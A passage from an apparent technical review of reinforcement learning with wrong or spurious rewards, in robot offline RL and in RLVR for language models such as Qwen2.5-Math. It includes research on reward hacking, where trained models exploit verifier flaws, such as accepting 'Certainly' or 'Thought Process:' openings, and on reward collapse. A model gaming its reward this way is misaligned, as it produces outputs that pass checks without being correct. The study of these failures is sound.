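Recordings of robots are easy to collect, but labelling them with rewards takes a lot of work. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) kept the true rewards on a small labelled dataset and gave every unlabelled record the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero.

The method is easy to justify when both datasets come from the same source. Suppose 1% of the records of every action have their true reward and the other 99% have zero. The average label is then 1% of the true reward for every action, and scaling all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. When the sources differ, the labels distort the ranking, but the learner can still use the extra records to learn what its actions lead to. Yu and colleagues show that the error from having too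 little data can grow with the square of the task's effective length, while the error from wrong labels grows only in proportion to it, so the case for adding the data is stronger in long tasks.

Their hopper experiments combined 10,000 labelled steps with about a million unlabelled ones. Scores are on D4RL's scale, where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Unlabelled data added with zero reward | Unlabelled data added with true reward |
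|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

Adding expert data helped greatly, even though its reward labels were lower than those of all the other data. With zero labels, two combinations did worse than the labelled data alone, for different reasons. Adding medium data to expert data gave the same poor result with true labels, so the zero labels did not cause the drop. Adding random data to medium data helped with true labels but hurt with zero labels.

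Zero labels also often beat a learned reward model. In a maze task for a four-legged robot, the method scored 82.7, against 17.2 for the labelled data alone and 0 when a network predicted the missing rewards. Yu and colleagues suggest that a reward model sometimes overestimates rewards and the policy then learns to exploit those errors, whereas a label at the minimum cannot be too high. On ten robot-arm tasks with camera images, the method's average success rate was 67.3%, against 60.8% without the unlabelled data and 66.4% with true labels. In all these experiments, however, some records had correct rewards.

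### Replacing every reward

Li and colleagues removed that remaining source of information by changing every label, and trained about 16,000 agents in all. They used three simulated robots from D4RL: the hopper, walker2d (a two-legged walker), and halfcheetah (a two-legged runner whose episodes always last 1,000 steps). Each robot has five datasets. The random set comes from an untrained controller, the medium set from a partly trained one, and the expert set from a fully trained one. The medium-replay set contains experience gathered by many controllers during training up to the medium level, and the medium-expert set combines medium and expert data.

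They compared five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI have proofs of pessimism, while CQL and IQL are popular in practice. The fifth, Decision Transformer, has no pessimism: it is a sequence model that learns to predict the recorded actions that go with a given return. Each score averages ten training runs, with 50 test episodes per run. These are some of the results for ATAC:

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
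|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 82.7 | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
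| Halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The clearest success came on the medium hopper data, where the length bias is so strong that a recorded episode's score is almost proportional to its length. The recorded hoppers stayed up for 457 steps on average, and agents trained on the true reward stayed up for 808. With any of the three wrong rewards, ATAC kept the hopper up for at least 997 of the 1,000 steps. But all three wrong rewards gave ATAC a better score than the true reward on only two of the 15 datasets, the random and medium hopper data.

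The success on the random hopper data is also more modest than it first appears. With the negated reward, the hopper stayed up for 959 steps and scored 30.5 on D4RL's scale, where the 1,000 points for staying upright through a full episode come to about 31. The agent had apparently learned to stay upright but hardly to move forward. This is still remarkable, because the hoppers in the dataset fell after 22 steps on average.

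### Where wrong rewards do harm

The medium-replay data contain many ways to stay upright, and which one the agents learned depended on the reward. PSPI scored 101.4 on the hopper with the true reward and 31.0 with the negated one. The agents trained with the negated reward stayed upright for all 1,000 steps in every episode but earned almost nothing beyond the points for survival. The theory predicts this result for a negated reward on such data.

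Halfcheetah's episodes all have the same length, so its data have no length bias. On the medium-expert data, ATAC trained with a negated reward scored 41.0, close to the 40.7 scored by the behaviour recorded in the medium data. The agent had evidently learned the slower of the two recorded ways of running. Similarly, on Walker2d, ATAC with a negated reward scored 72.7 on both the medium and the medium-expert data, so the expert recordings did not improve its score.

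Halfcheetah and walker2d agents trained only on expert data reached roughly expert level with wrong rewards under all five algorithms. Those datasets contain little to imitate except good running. CQL and IQL often failed on the expert hopper data, though the reward may have had little to do with it.

Changing the reward barely affected Decision Transformer's scores on several datasets. With all four rewards, it scored between 62.4 and 63.5 on the medium hopper data and between 78.3 and 81.1 on the medium-expert halfcheetah data. The survival instinct cannot explain this, because Decision Transformer has no pessimism. Li and colleagues suggest that it may be insensitive to the reward because it does not explicitly maximise returns. With zero rewards, for instance, every recorded return is zero, so the target return gives no guidance and the model imitates the data.

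### How the choice of settings helped

The researchers used the true reward to choose how pessimistic each algorithm should be. For each dataset and each reward, they tried up to four levels of pessimism, kept the one with the best true score, and trained ten new agents with it. Someone who has only wrong labels would have to guess the level, and might get lower scores than the published ones.

The chosen settings also provide some evidence for the theory. In ATAC, a smaller coefficient $\beta$ on the penalty for contradicting the data means more pessimism. On all five hopper datasets, the best $\beta$ for the negated reward was at least ten times smaller than for the zero or random reward. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which an agent with negative rewards needed the most pessimism to keep from leaving the data.

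With two runs per setting, however, the choice of setting is noisy. PSPI, trained with random rewards on the medium-expert hopper data, averaged 101.1 in the runs used to choose its setting but 58.8 in the ten new runs.

### Removing the falls

When Li and colleagues trained agents on wrong rewards, they deleted the records of falls from the hopper and walker2d data so that falling would not count as surviving. Removing only the terminal flag would not have worked, because D4RL fills in a placeholder for the state after a fall. As a result of the deletion, agents trained on true and wrong rewards had different data as well as different reward labels. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained agents on the true reward with the falls removed.

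| Algorithm and dataset | True reward, falls kept | True reward, falls removed | Zero, falls removed | Random, falls removed | Negated, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, hopper random | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| ATAC, hopper medium | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| IQL, walker2d medium | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| CQL, walker2d medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
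| CQL, walker2d expert | 108.3 | 108.3 | 108.2 | 108.0 | 108.1 |

Removing the falls usually changed little for ATAC and PSPI, except on the random hopper data. There, the removal alone raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8, about the same as its scores with zero or random rewards. Only the negated reward still gave a clearly higher score.

Removing the falls from the medium walker2d data was enough to ruin CQL, even with the true reward. Its score dropped from 81.4 to 2.1. With the falls removed and a wrong reward, it scored at most 14.5. CQL failed in the same way on the medium-replay and medium-expert data, though not on the expert data. Giving it the same network design as ATAC did not help. Li and colleagues suspect that the lack of terminal signals makes the training of its value estimates unstable. With the falls removed, IQL did better on the medium walker2d data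 with each wrong reward than with the true one. Nobody trained these agents on wrong rewards with the falls kept, so the experiment cannot show how much harm the wrong rewards did to CQL or IQL.

### Robot-arm tasks with a goal

The second set of experiments used 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens doors, pushes objects or inserts pegs. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded 110 attempts, 10 by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with random noise added to its actions. They then tested each trained agent on 50 goals that were not in the data.

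A good agent finishes these tasks quickly, so a wrong reward can favor failure. The true reward is scaled to lie between −1 and 0, which makes the negated reward positive. A failed attempt lasts 500 steps, so it generally collects far more negated reward than a quick success. To still prefer success, the learner has to assign a low value to running out of time and carry that value back through hundreds of steps.

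ATAC often performed well even when trained with the wrong reward. In the peg-insertion task, it succeeded in 82% of tests with the true reward and 92% with the negated one, compared with 58% for behaviour cloning. In the target-reaching task, its success rate was between 81% and 86% with each of the four rewards (true, zero, random and negated), compared with 59% for cloning. In the drawer-opening task, however, its success rate fell from 72% with the true reward to 35% with zero rewards, and cloning did better than both at 88%. CQL opened doors in 82% of tests with the true reward but in none with the negated one.

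The result depends on the terminal flags that the researchers added to successful attempts. In the unmodified benchmark, successful and failed attempts all last 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say that such data generally have no positive bias. The Meta-World experiments therefore show that a designer can create a useful bias by marking success, even when the rewards are wrong.

### A test of safety

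The theory also implies that an agent trained only on safe records should stay safe. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots earn rewards for a task and incur costs for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every record with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. Because they used the true reward, the experiment tests the effect of the survival instinct on safety but not robustness to wrong rewards.

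On the benchmark's scale, an agent counts as safe if its total cost is at most 1. ATAC met this limit on 9 of the 16 datasets, PSPI on 6, and the best specialised safety algorithm for each dataset on 7. The two ordinary offline algorithms thus did about as well as methods designed for safety, even though they used less data and had no cost limit to aim for. However, ATAC still exceeded the limit on seven datasets, so it can hardly be called intrinsically safe.

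ATAC did worst on the four circle tasks, where its costs ranged from 2.79 to 5.96. Li and colleagues suggest that these datasets are hard to learn from safely, since other algorithms also struggled with them. That can explain only part of the gap, because on one circle task a specialised algorithm kept its cost to 0.69, compared with 2.79 for ATAC. The filtering may also have contributed by leaving no policy that can stay within the remaining records.

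### Estimating how much the data contribute

Li and colleagues propose to measure positive data bias by training an algorithm on the three wrong rewards and scoring the agents by the true one. If $J_{\text{zero}}$, $J_{\text{rand}}$ and $J_{\text{neg}}$ are the resulting scores and $\hat J^{*}$ is an estimate of the best possible score, then

$$\text{estimated positive bias}=\frac{\hat J^{*}}{\max\{\hat J^{*}-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}},J_{\text{neg}}),\;0\}}$$

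The denominator is how far the worst wrong-reward agent falls short of the expert's score, $\hat J^{*}=100$. On the medium hopper data, ATAC's worst score was 91.5, so the estimate is $100/8.5\approx 11.8$. On the medium-replay data, the worst score was 48.1, so the estimate is $100/51.9\approx 1.9$. On the expert hopper data, all three scores exceed 100, so the denominator is zero and the estimated bias is infinite. If the worst agent scored 0, the estimate would be 1.

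The estimate is sensitive to $\hat J^{*}$ when the shortfall is small. ATAC scored 111 on the expert hopper data, so 100 is not the best possible score. Raising $\hat J^{*}$ to 110 lowers the estimate for the medium data from 11.8 to 5.9 but barely changes it for medium-replay. The estimate also depends on the algorithm. For the same medium hopper data and $\hat J^{*}=100$, IQL gives 2.1 and CQL gives 1.6. The formal definition takes the worst case over a whole set of rewards, but the estimate uses only three, so it can miss a reward that would lower performance more.

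A low value can also arise either because wrong rewards hurt performance or because agents did poorly even with the true reward. ATAC's estimate for the random hopper data is only 1.2, although wrong rewards did at least as well there as the true one. The estimate is low because the formula compares agents with the best possible hopper, and no algorithm came near that level when trained on recordings of an untrained controller.

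### What this means for benchmarks and data collection

A good score on a dataset such as medium hopper is weak evidence that an algorithm can use rewards, because ATAC does at least as well there without correct ones. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers also train each algorithm on wrong rewards, as a control, to tell what it learned from the reward apart from what it would have learned anyway. Shin and colleagues had instead kept only the tasks on which switching to constant rewards lowered the score by at least about 20% of the gap between the true-reward score and the worst uninformative baseline. This left five of their 17 datasets: both mazes, a traffic simulation, a kitchen robot and halfcheetah's random data.

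Either check can mislead if the algorithm is weak. AWR scored 1,046 on the medium-replay hopper data with the true reward and 1,127 with a constant one, so Shin and colleagues recorded no loss. But 1,046 is only about 33 on D4RL's scale. ATAC later scored 101.5 on medium-replay hopper data with the true reward and far less with every wrong one, so the reward mattered a great deal on this kind of data, but only for an algorithm that could exploit it.

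In the hopper experiments, the medium-replay recordings are more varied than the medium ones but much worse on average, scoring 15.0 against 44.3. ATAC scored higher with the medium-replay data when trained on the true reward (101.5 against 84.8), but lower when trained on the negated reward (48.1 against 91.5). Whether to collect varied data therefore depends on how much one trusts the reward.

Adding unlabelled data doesn't remove that dependence. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, in tasks with a linear structure, such data can teach a learner how the environment behaves but cannot reduce its uncertainty about the reward. Selecting the data can still help. Yu and colleagues added only the unlabelled records that the learner's own cautious value estimates rated highly, again with a reward of zero. On the hopper task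 where adding random data had cut the score from 28.7 to 9.9, this selection raised it to 33.2.

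## Language models trained on random, formatting and wrong-answer rewards

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved under all six rewards in the main comparison by Shao and colleagues, even though a wrong reward in RLVR could lead a language model far from competent behaviour. Pessimism keeps an offline learner close to its recorded data, but a model in RLVR trains on responses it writes itself, so its training data change as its behaviour changes.

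### Six rewards for one model

They trained the model with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. For each batch, they sampled 16 responses to each of 64 problems and updated the weights eight times, using 128 responses per update. A run of 300 steps took about a day on eight GPUs. They left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, partly because it would have complicated the analysis.

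Only the reward differed between runs. The ground-truth reward was the standard reward for correct answers. For the majority-vote reward, the untrained model answered each problem 64 times, and its most common answer became the answer key, right or wrong. The incorrect-label reward used the same votes, but only on problems where the most common answer was wrong. The format reward gave 1 to any response with something in the answer box the model was instructed to use. The random reward was a coin flip for each response.

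The sixth reward was correct, but the model trained repeatedly on a single problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had introduced this method in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*.

Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500. The gains below are in percentage points.

| Reward | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps | Accuracy after 300 steps |
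|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 28.8 | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | 27.0 | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| One example | not reported | 26.0 | 75.4% |
| Incorrect labels | 24.2 | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | 15.6 | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | 22.0 | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Most of the rewards took effect within the first 50 steps. The random reward was slower, and accuracy was still rising after step 150. With the format reward, accuracy fell over the second half of training, and the model lost more than a third of its earlier gain.

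Shao and colleagues also rewarded responses at random with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 instead of 0.5, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points each time. At 0.001, only about one problem in 63 has any rewarded response among its 16 responses, so a typical batch of 64 problems contains only one whose responses change the model.

The reported gains changed between versions of the study. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a May 2025 Interconnects post by one of the co-authors, lists gains of 24.6 points for ground-truth rewards, 15.8 for random rewards and 19.8 for format rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who criticise the starting scores in this line of work, quote a version with a gain of 16.4 for format rewards. A five-point gap between two of these rewards therefore means little, but a 20-point gain over the untrained model is too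 large to dismiss because of these changes.

### Harder and newer tests

Shao and colleagues also tested the models on problems from two American school competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. They report similar trends on the AMC. The text of the June 2025 version gives AMC gains of 13.8, 24.1 and 21.4 points for format, incorrect and random rewards, but these are probably a copying error because they are identical to the MATH-500 gains.

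On AIME 2024, the ground-truth reward added 15.3 points, the format reward 10.3, and the incorrect and random rewards 10.2 each. The test has only 30 questions, so a ten-point gain means three more correct answers per attempt, averaged over eight attempts.

The wrong rewards helped much less on AIME 2025. Its questions appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised them. The ground-truth reward had a clear advantage on this test, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, or at most one or two questions.

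### The same rewards on other models

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models, including general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, Meta's Llama 3 models, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, whose training data is public.

| Model | MATH-500 before training | Which rewards helped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | All six |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | All, but the random reward only after 100 steps |
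| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | Clear gains from all except the random reward |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | Clear gains from all except the random reward |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | Only the informative ones |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | Substantial gains only from ground truth |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | Substantial gains only from ground truth; format and incorrect labels did harm |

Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started within a point of each other in accuracy, yet only the Qwen model improved under the random reward, so low starting accuracy alone cannot explain the pattern. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, since models from the same family, trained on similar data, responded similarly. Smaller Qwen models benefited less from random rewards, and the researchers conjecture that larger models retain more knowledge for the training to bring out.

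Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated part of the experiment with the same set-up. Random and incorrect-label rewards again raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. They also tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions, and found only marginal gains. Shao and colleagues likewise saw little improvement from nearly any reward in models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

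The effect has also appeared outside Qwen and mathematics. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on logic puzzles, but only on two kinds. Which model benefits may therefore depend on the task.

The choice of model matters for the whole field because researchers have relied heavily on one family, Qwen. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used it. Shao and colleagues recommend that future studies test several model families and include spurious rewards as a control. Li and colleagues had already made the same proposal for offline reinforcement learning.

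### What a format reward teaches

The format reward ignores whether the answer is right, but a response's format affects how it is graded. If the grader checks only the answer box, it marks a response wrong when the box is empty, even if the right answer appears elsewhere in the text. Training the model to fill the box can then raise its score without making it better at mathematics.

The model must also finish its response to fill the box, so a response that repeats itself until it hits the length limit earns no format reward. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell into repetition on up to about 20% of MATH-500 problems, and the 1.5B version on about 40%, compared with about 2% for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. Learning to finish could therefore help the two Qwen models much more than the Llama model.

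The model quickly learns all that the formatting reward can teach it. Once all 16 responses to a problem have a filled box, they earn the same reward, and the problem no longer changes the model. If one response lacks a filled box, it gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get 0.26 each. The reward does not depend on whether the boxed answer is correct, which may be why the model's performance fell after step 150.

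### Practising one problem

According to Wang and colleagues, much of the benefit of training on a single example also came from the format. For comparison, they put the solved example in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 22.4% to 37.4%. Shao and colleagues also obtained 75.4% by training on one example.

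In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues still got better results from training than from any prompt, and concluded that training adds something that neither a format reward nor an example in the prompt easily provides. However, the method is sensitive to details. When Shao and colleagues used it without the term that encourages varied output, Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while the model that Wang and colleagues had released scored 71.2% in the same evaluation.

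### Wrong labels do not single out correct answers for punishment

Rewarding one wrong answer sounds like the reverse of rewarding the right one, but the two differ a great deal in what they do to a group of responses. Suppose that, of 16 responses to a problem, four are correct, six give the model's favourite wrong answer, four give various other wrong answers, and two never reach an answer. GRPO then assigns these advantages:

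| Response | Number | Ground truth | Incorrect label | Inverted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | +1.73 | −0.77 | −1.73 |
| Favourite wrong answer | 6 | −0.58 | +1.29 | +0.58 |
| Other wrong answer | 4 | −0.58 | −0.77 | +0.58 |
| No readable answer | 2 | −0.58 | −0.77 | +0.58 |

The inverted reward strongly discourages correct responses and favours all others, including those with no answer. The incorrect-label reward scores a correct response no lower than an unfinished one or a wrong answer that doesn't match the label. It teaches the model a wrong answer to this problem, but also to finish its response and put an answer in the box. Shao and colleagues give this as one reason the reward helps, and another is that many wrong labels are close to the correct answer.

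Some of the "wrong" labels may be correct. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong to use as labels, and later found that 16.4% of them were correct because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. Shao and colleagues also kept answers that did not match the key, so their labels may contain the same kind of error.

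That study also found that training on labels drawn from the model's own mistakes gives lower accuracy than training on correct labels. With 10% wrong labels, accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower, and with 100% it was 9.8 points lower (9.0 on MATH-500 alone). This seems to contradict Shao and colleagues, but they report gains over the untrained model. Their incorrect labels also did worse than correct ones, with a gain of 24.1 points against 29.1.

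The harm was also greater than single-answer accuracy suggests. When models could try each problem several times and needed only one correct answer, those trained on these wrong labels did worse than the untrained model. The training had apparently narrowed the range of answers they gave, eliminating some correct ones.

### Votes and confidence

A majority-vote reward contains no outside information about the answers, but how often the model gives an answer can indicate whether it is correct. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers to each problem and compared how often each answer appeared with whether it was correct. Frequent answers were mostly correct, and rare ones were mostly wrong. Moderately frequent answers were unpredictable.

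Most rewards can also be correct even when the majority label is wrong. At the start of one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When a model is uncertain, its wrong answers vary, so few of them match the wrong label. The other wrong answers correctly receive a reward of 0.

Unlike random rewards, rewards based on majority votes have helped models outside the Qwen family. Yu and colleagues trained models on the unlabelled test questions themselves, using the current model's majority vote on each question as its label. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 rose from 48.6% to 63.7%, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's rose from 32.7% to 73.0%.

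GRPO makes the unreliable labels count for more. If $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group match the label, each of them receives an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

With 32 responses, the advantage of a response that matches the voted label is 0.58 when 24 responses agree and 2.65 when only four do. Giving rare successes more weight makes sense when a true answer key confirms them, but when the label comes from a vote, weak agreement means the label itself is doubtful. Removing the normalisation raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500, and from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024.

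Yu and colleagues then combined fixed advantages with a filter that drops answers of medium frequency, and added a final stage in which the model imitates its own majority answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the fixed advantages and filter raised the average over three benchmarks from 45.9% to 47.0%. The imitation stage then raised it to 52.9%, so most of this model's improvement came from relying even more heavily on the majority.

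Confidence rewards use no labels. Some reward the model for low policy entropy, which means concentrating its probability on few continuations, and others reward it for scoring high on a measure of its own certainty. Both reinforce what the model already tends to write, which helps if its most likely answers are usually right. Wu and colleagues note in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that such methods produced large gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sometimes matching supervised training, but did not transfer to Llama or OLMo.

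A model can raise any reward of this kind by becoming more uniform instead of more accurate. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study every reward that a model computed from its own outputs eventually led to collapse, within roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 over about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Shao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by taking the votes once, before training, so that the labels could not change as the model changed.

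The damage may not show in average accuracy. In another study from the survey, which pooled results from three models, training on self-generated rewards left the models unable to solve 21.6% of the problems they were tested on and newly able to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. In one experiment, adding correct labels from outside the model for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, as long as the researchers chose those problems carefully instead of at random.

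### What J says about learning

The number $J$, the average reward of a correct answer minus that of an incorrect one, offers a way to put these rewards in order. Let $p$ be the share of incorrect responses to a problem. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so before it divides by the standard deviation, the average advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{correct}]=pJ,\qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{incorrect}]=-(1-p)J$$

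With a perfect verifier and half the responses correct, these are +0.5 and −0.5. A verifier with $J=0.2$ gives +0.1 and −0.1, so the training signal points in the same direction but is a fifth as strong. Both values are zero at $J=0$, and their signs flip when $J$ is negative.

Rad and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Rate or Fate?* that the sign of $J$ determines whether training leads to learning, drift or collapse. In their model, as long as $J$ is positive, the probability of incorrect answers eventually shrinks towards zero, and noise mainly changes how long learning takes.

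### When the verifier makes mistakes

Real training runs move in the direction this theory predicts but often end at a lower score than it suggests. In the code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi report them, a model trained without noise scored 20.8. At $J=0.3$, it scored 16.0 when the verifier mostly rejected correct programs and 14.6 when it mostly accepted incorrect ones. The theory depends only on $J$, so it predicts the same score in both cases. A limited training budget could explain why both scores fell short, but not why they differ.

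How the errors are distributed also matters. In one study, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered the best validation reward by less than 2 points, while reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another study, which used a fixed training time, a penalty for drifting from the original model and no clipping, random errors caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

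Ordinary weak verifiers seem fairly harmless if the model cannot exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines unit tests that accept some faulty programs but still separate good from bad on average, so that $J$ is well above zero. The share of faulty programs that passed shrank in one of three model families, as the theory predicts, and stayed level in the other two. According to Gupta and Joshi, the lenient tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. Still, close to half of the reward that the tests wrongly gave went to programs with real bugs.

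Errors that the model can trigger at will are much worse. The arithmetic experiment in which wrongly accepting the word "python" ruined a model also tested a verifier that wrongly accepted any response opening with "Certainly". Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. In another study, a language model acting as judge tended to approve responses that opened as if reasoning were about to follow. After training, 94.26% of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

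A verifier can thus have a high $J$ before training and still mislead the model. In one study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate lowered a model's score below its starting value, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate raised it. If correct and incorrect answers are equally common, 81% accuracy corresponds to $J=0.62$, at which the theory predicts steady learning. However, the theory's formula assumes that a judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, which is rarely true.

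### Rewards that really are negated

Several groups have trained language models on rewards that generally favour incorrect answers, and the models got worse. Rad and colleagues found this in code generation whenever $J$ was below zero. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which graders used a list of criteria to judge open-ended answers. Negating the criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some of them out did only moderate harm.

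The most direct comparison with the incorrect-label reward is in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, because Wu and colleagues tested both on the same model and the same problems. They generated long arithmetic expressions, which no model could have seen before, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them. Since the answers have many decimals and an exact match is rare, they gave partial credit. For a model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$, the correct reward was

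$$r=1-0.5\,\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 8,586, a response that is off by 10 still earns about 0.5, and a response of 0 earns almost nothing.

The correct reward steadily improved the model, while the inverted reward quickly destroyed its ability to do the calculations. This collapse would be expected if the researchers inverted this formula by taking $1-r$, because answering 0 to every problem would then earn almost the full reward. Under the incorrect-label and random rewards, the model stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains, which faded as the expressions grew from five steps to ten. Training on incorrect labels therefore did much less harm than actually inverting the reward, but it helped little on these unfamiliar problems.

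### Where the theory and the results part

The table below gives an estimate of $J$ for each reward. In it, $c$ is the share of majority labels that are correct. Where a label is wrong, $q$ is the share of incorrect responses that match it. For the format reward, $b$ is the share of incorrect responses with a filled box, and the estimate assumes that every correct response has a filled box.

| Reward | Correct response earns on average | Incorrect response earns on average | J | Result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
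|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | +29.1 on MATH-500 |
| Majority vote | $c$ | $(1-c)q$ | $c-(1-c)q$ | +27.1 on MATH-500 |
| Format | 1 | $b$ | $1-b$ | +13.8 on MATH-500 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +21.4 on MATH-500 |
| Incorrect label | 0 | $q$ | $-q$ | +24.1 on MATH-500 |
| Inverted | 0 | 1 | −1 | Rapid collapse on new arithmetic problems |

The results at the two ends of the table fit the theory. The majority-voting result does too, because even if only 37% of the labels are correct, $J$ is about 0.31 when one incorrect response in ten matches a wrong label. The gains from the three rewards in the middle are in the reverse of the order $J$ predicts. The format reward has the highest $J$ of the three but gave the smallest gain after 300 steps, and the incorrect-label reward has a negative $J$ but gave the largest.

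The mismatch has an ordinary explanation for two of these three rewards. The format reward starts with a positive $J$, but $b$ approaches 1 as the model learns to fill the box, so the signal disappears. The incorrect-label reward is higher for some wrong answers than for others, which a single number for all incorrect answers cannot capture. Its $J$ also describes only the problems used in training. The model may well learn wrong answers to those problems, while the habit of finishing its work and filling the box improves its score on MATH-500. If 16.4% of the labels were correct, $J$ would be positive whenever fewer than about one in five incorrect responses matched a wrong label.

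The gain from random rewards is harder to explain, because a random reward meets the assumption behind $J$ exactly. Its errors do not depend on what the model writes, and it does not favour filled boxes, near misses or popular answers. Rad and colleagues found no learning at $J=0$ in code generation, and Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the reward on half the problems. Shao and colleagues now attribute the gain of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the clipping rule in GRPO, which can strengthen a model's existing behaviours even when the reward carries no information. The first version of their paper, in June 2025, left the exact mechanism for future work.

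## How random rewards can change a model: clipping, entropy and chance

Researchers disagree about whether clipping explains this gain. Shao and colleagues (ICML 2026) found no reliable gain without clipping, but Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) often saw accuracy rise with clipping switched off.

### The GRPO objective with coin-flip rewards

For each prompt $x$, GRPO samples $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ from the model as it stands, written $\pi_{\text{old}}$. It then changes the weights $\theta$ to increase

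$$\mathcal J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(w_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

The ratio $w_{i,t}$ compares the current probability of token $t$ in response $i$ with its probability when the model wrote the response:

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

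A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. With the usual clip ratio of $\varepsilon=0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Every token in a response has the same advantage,

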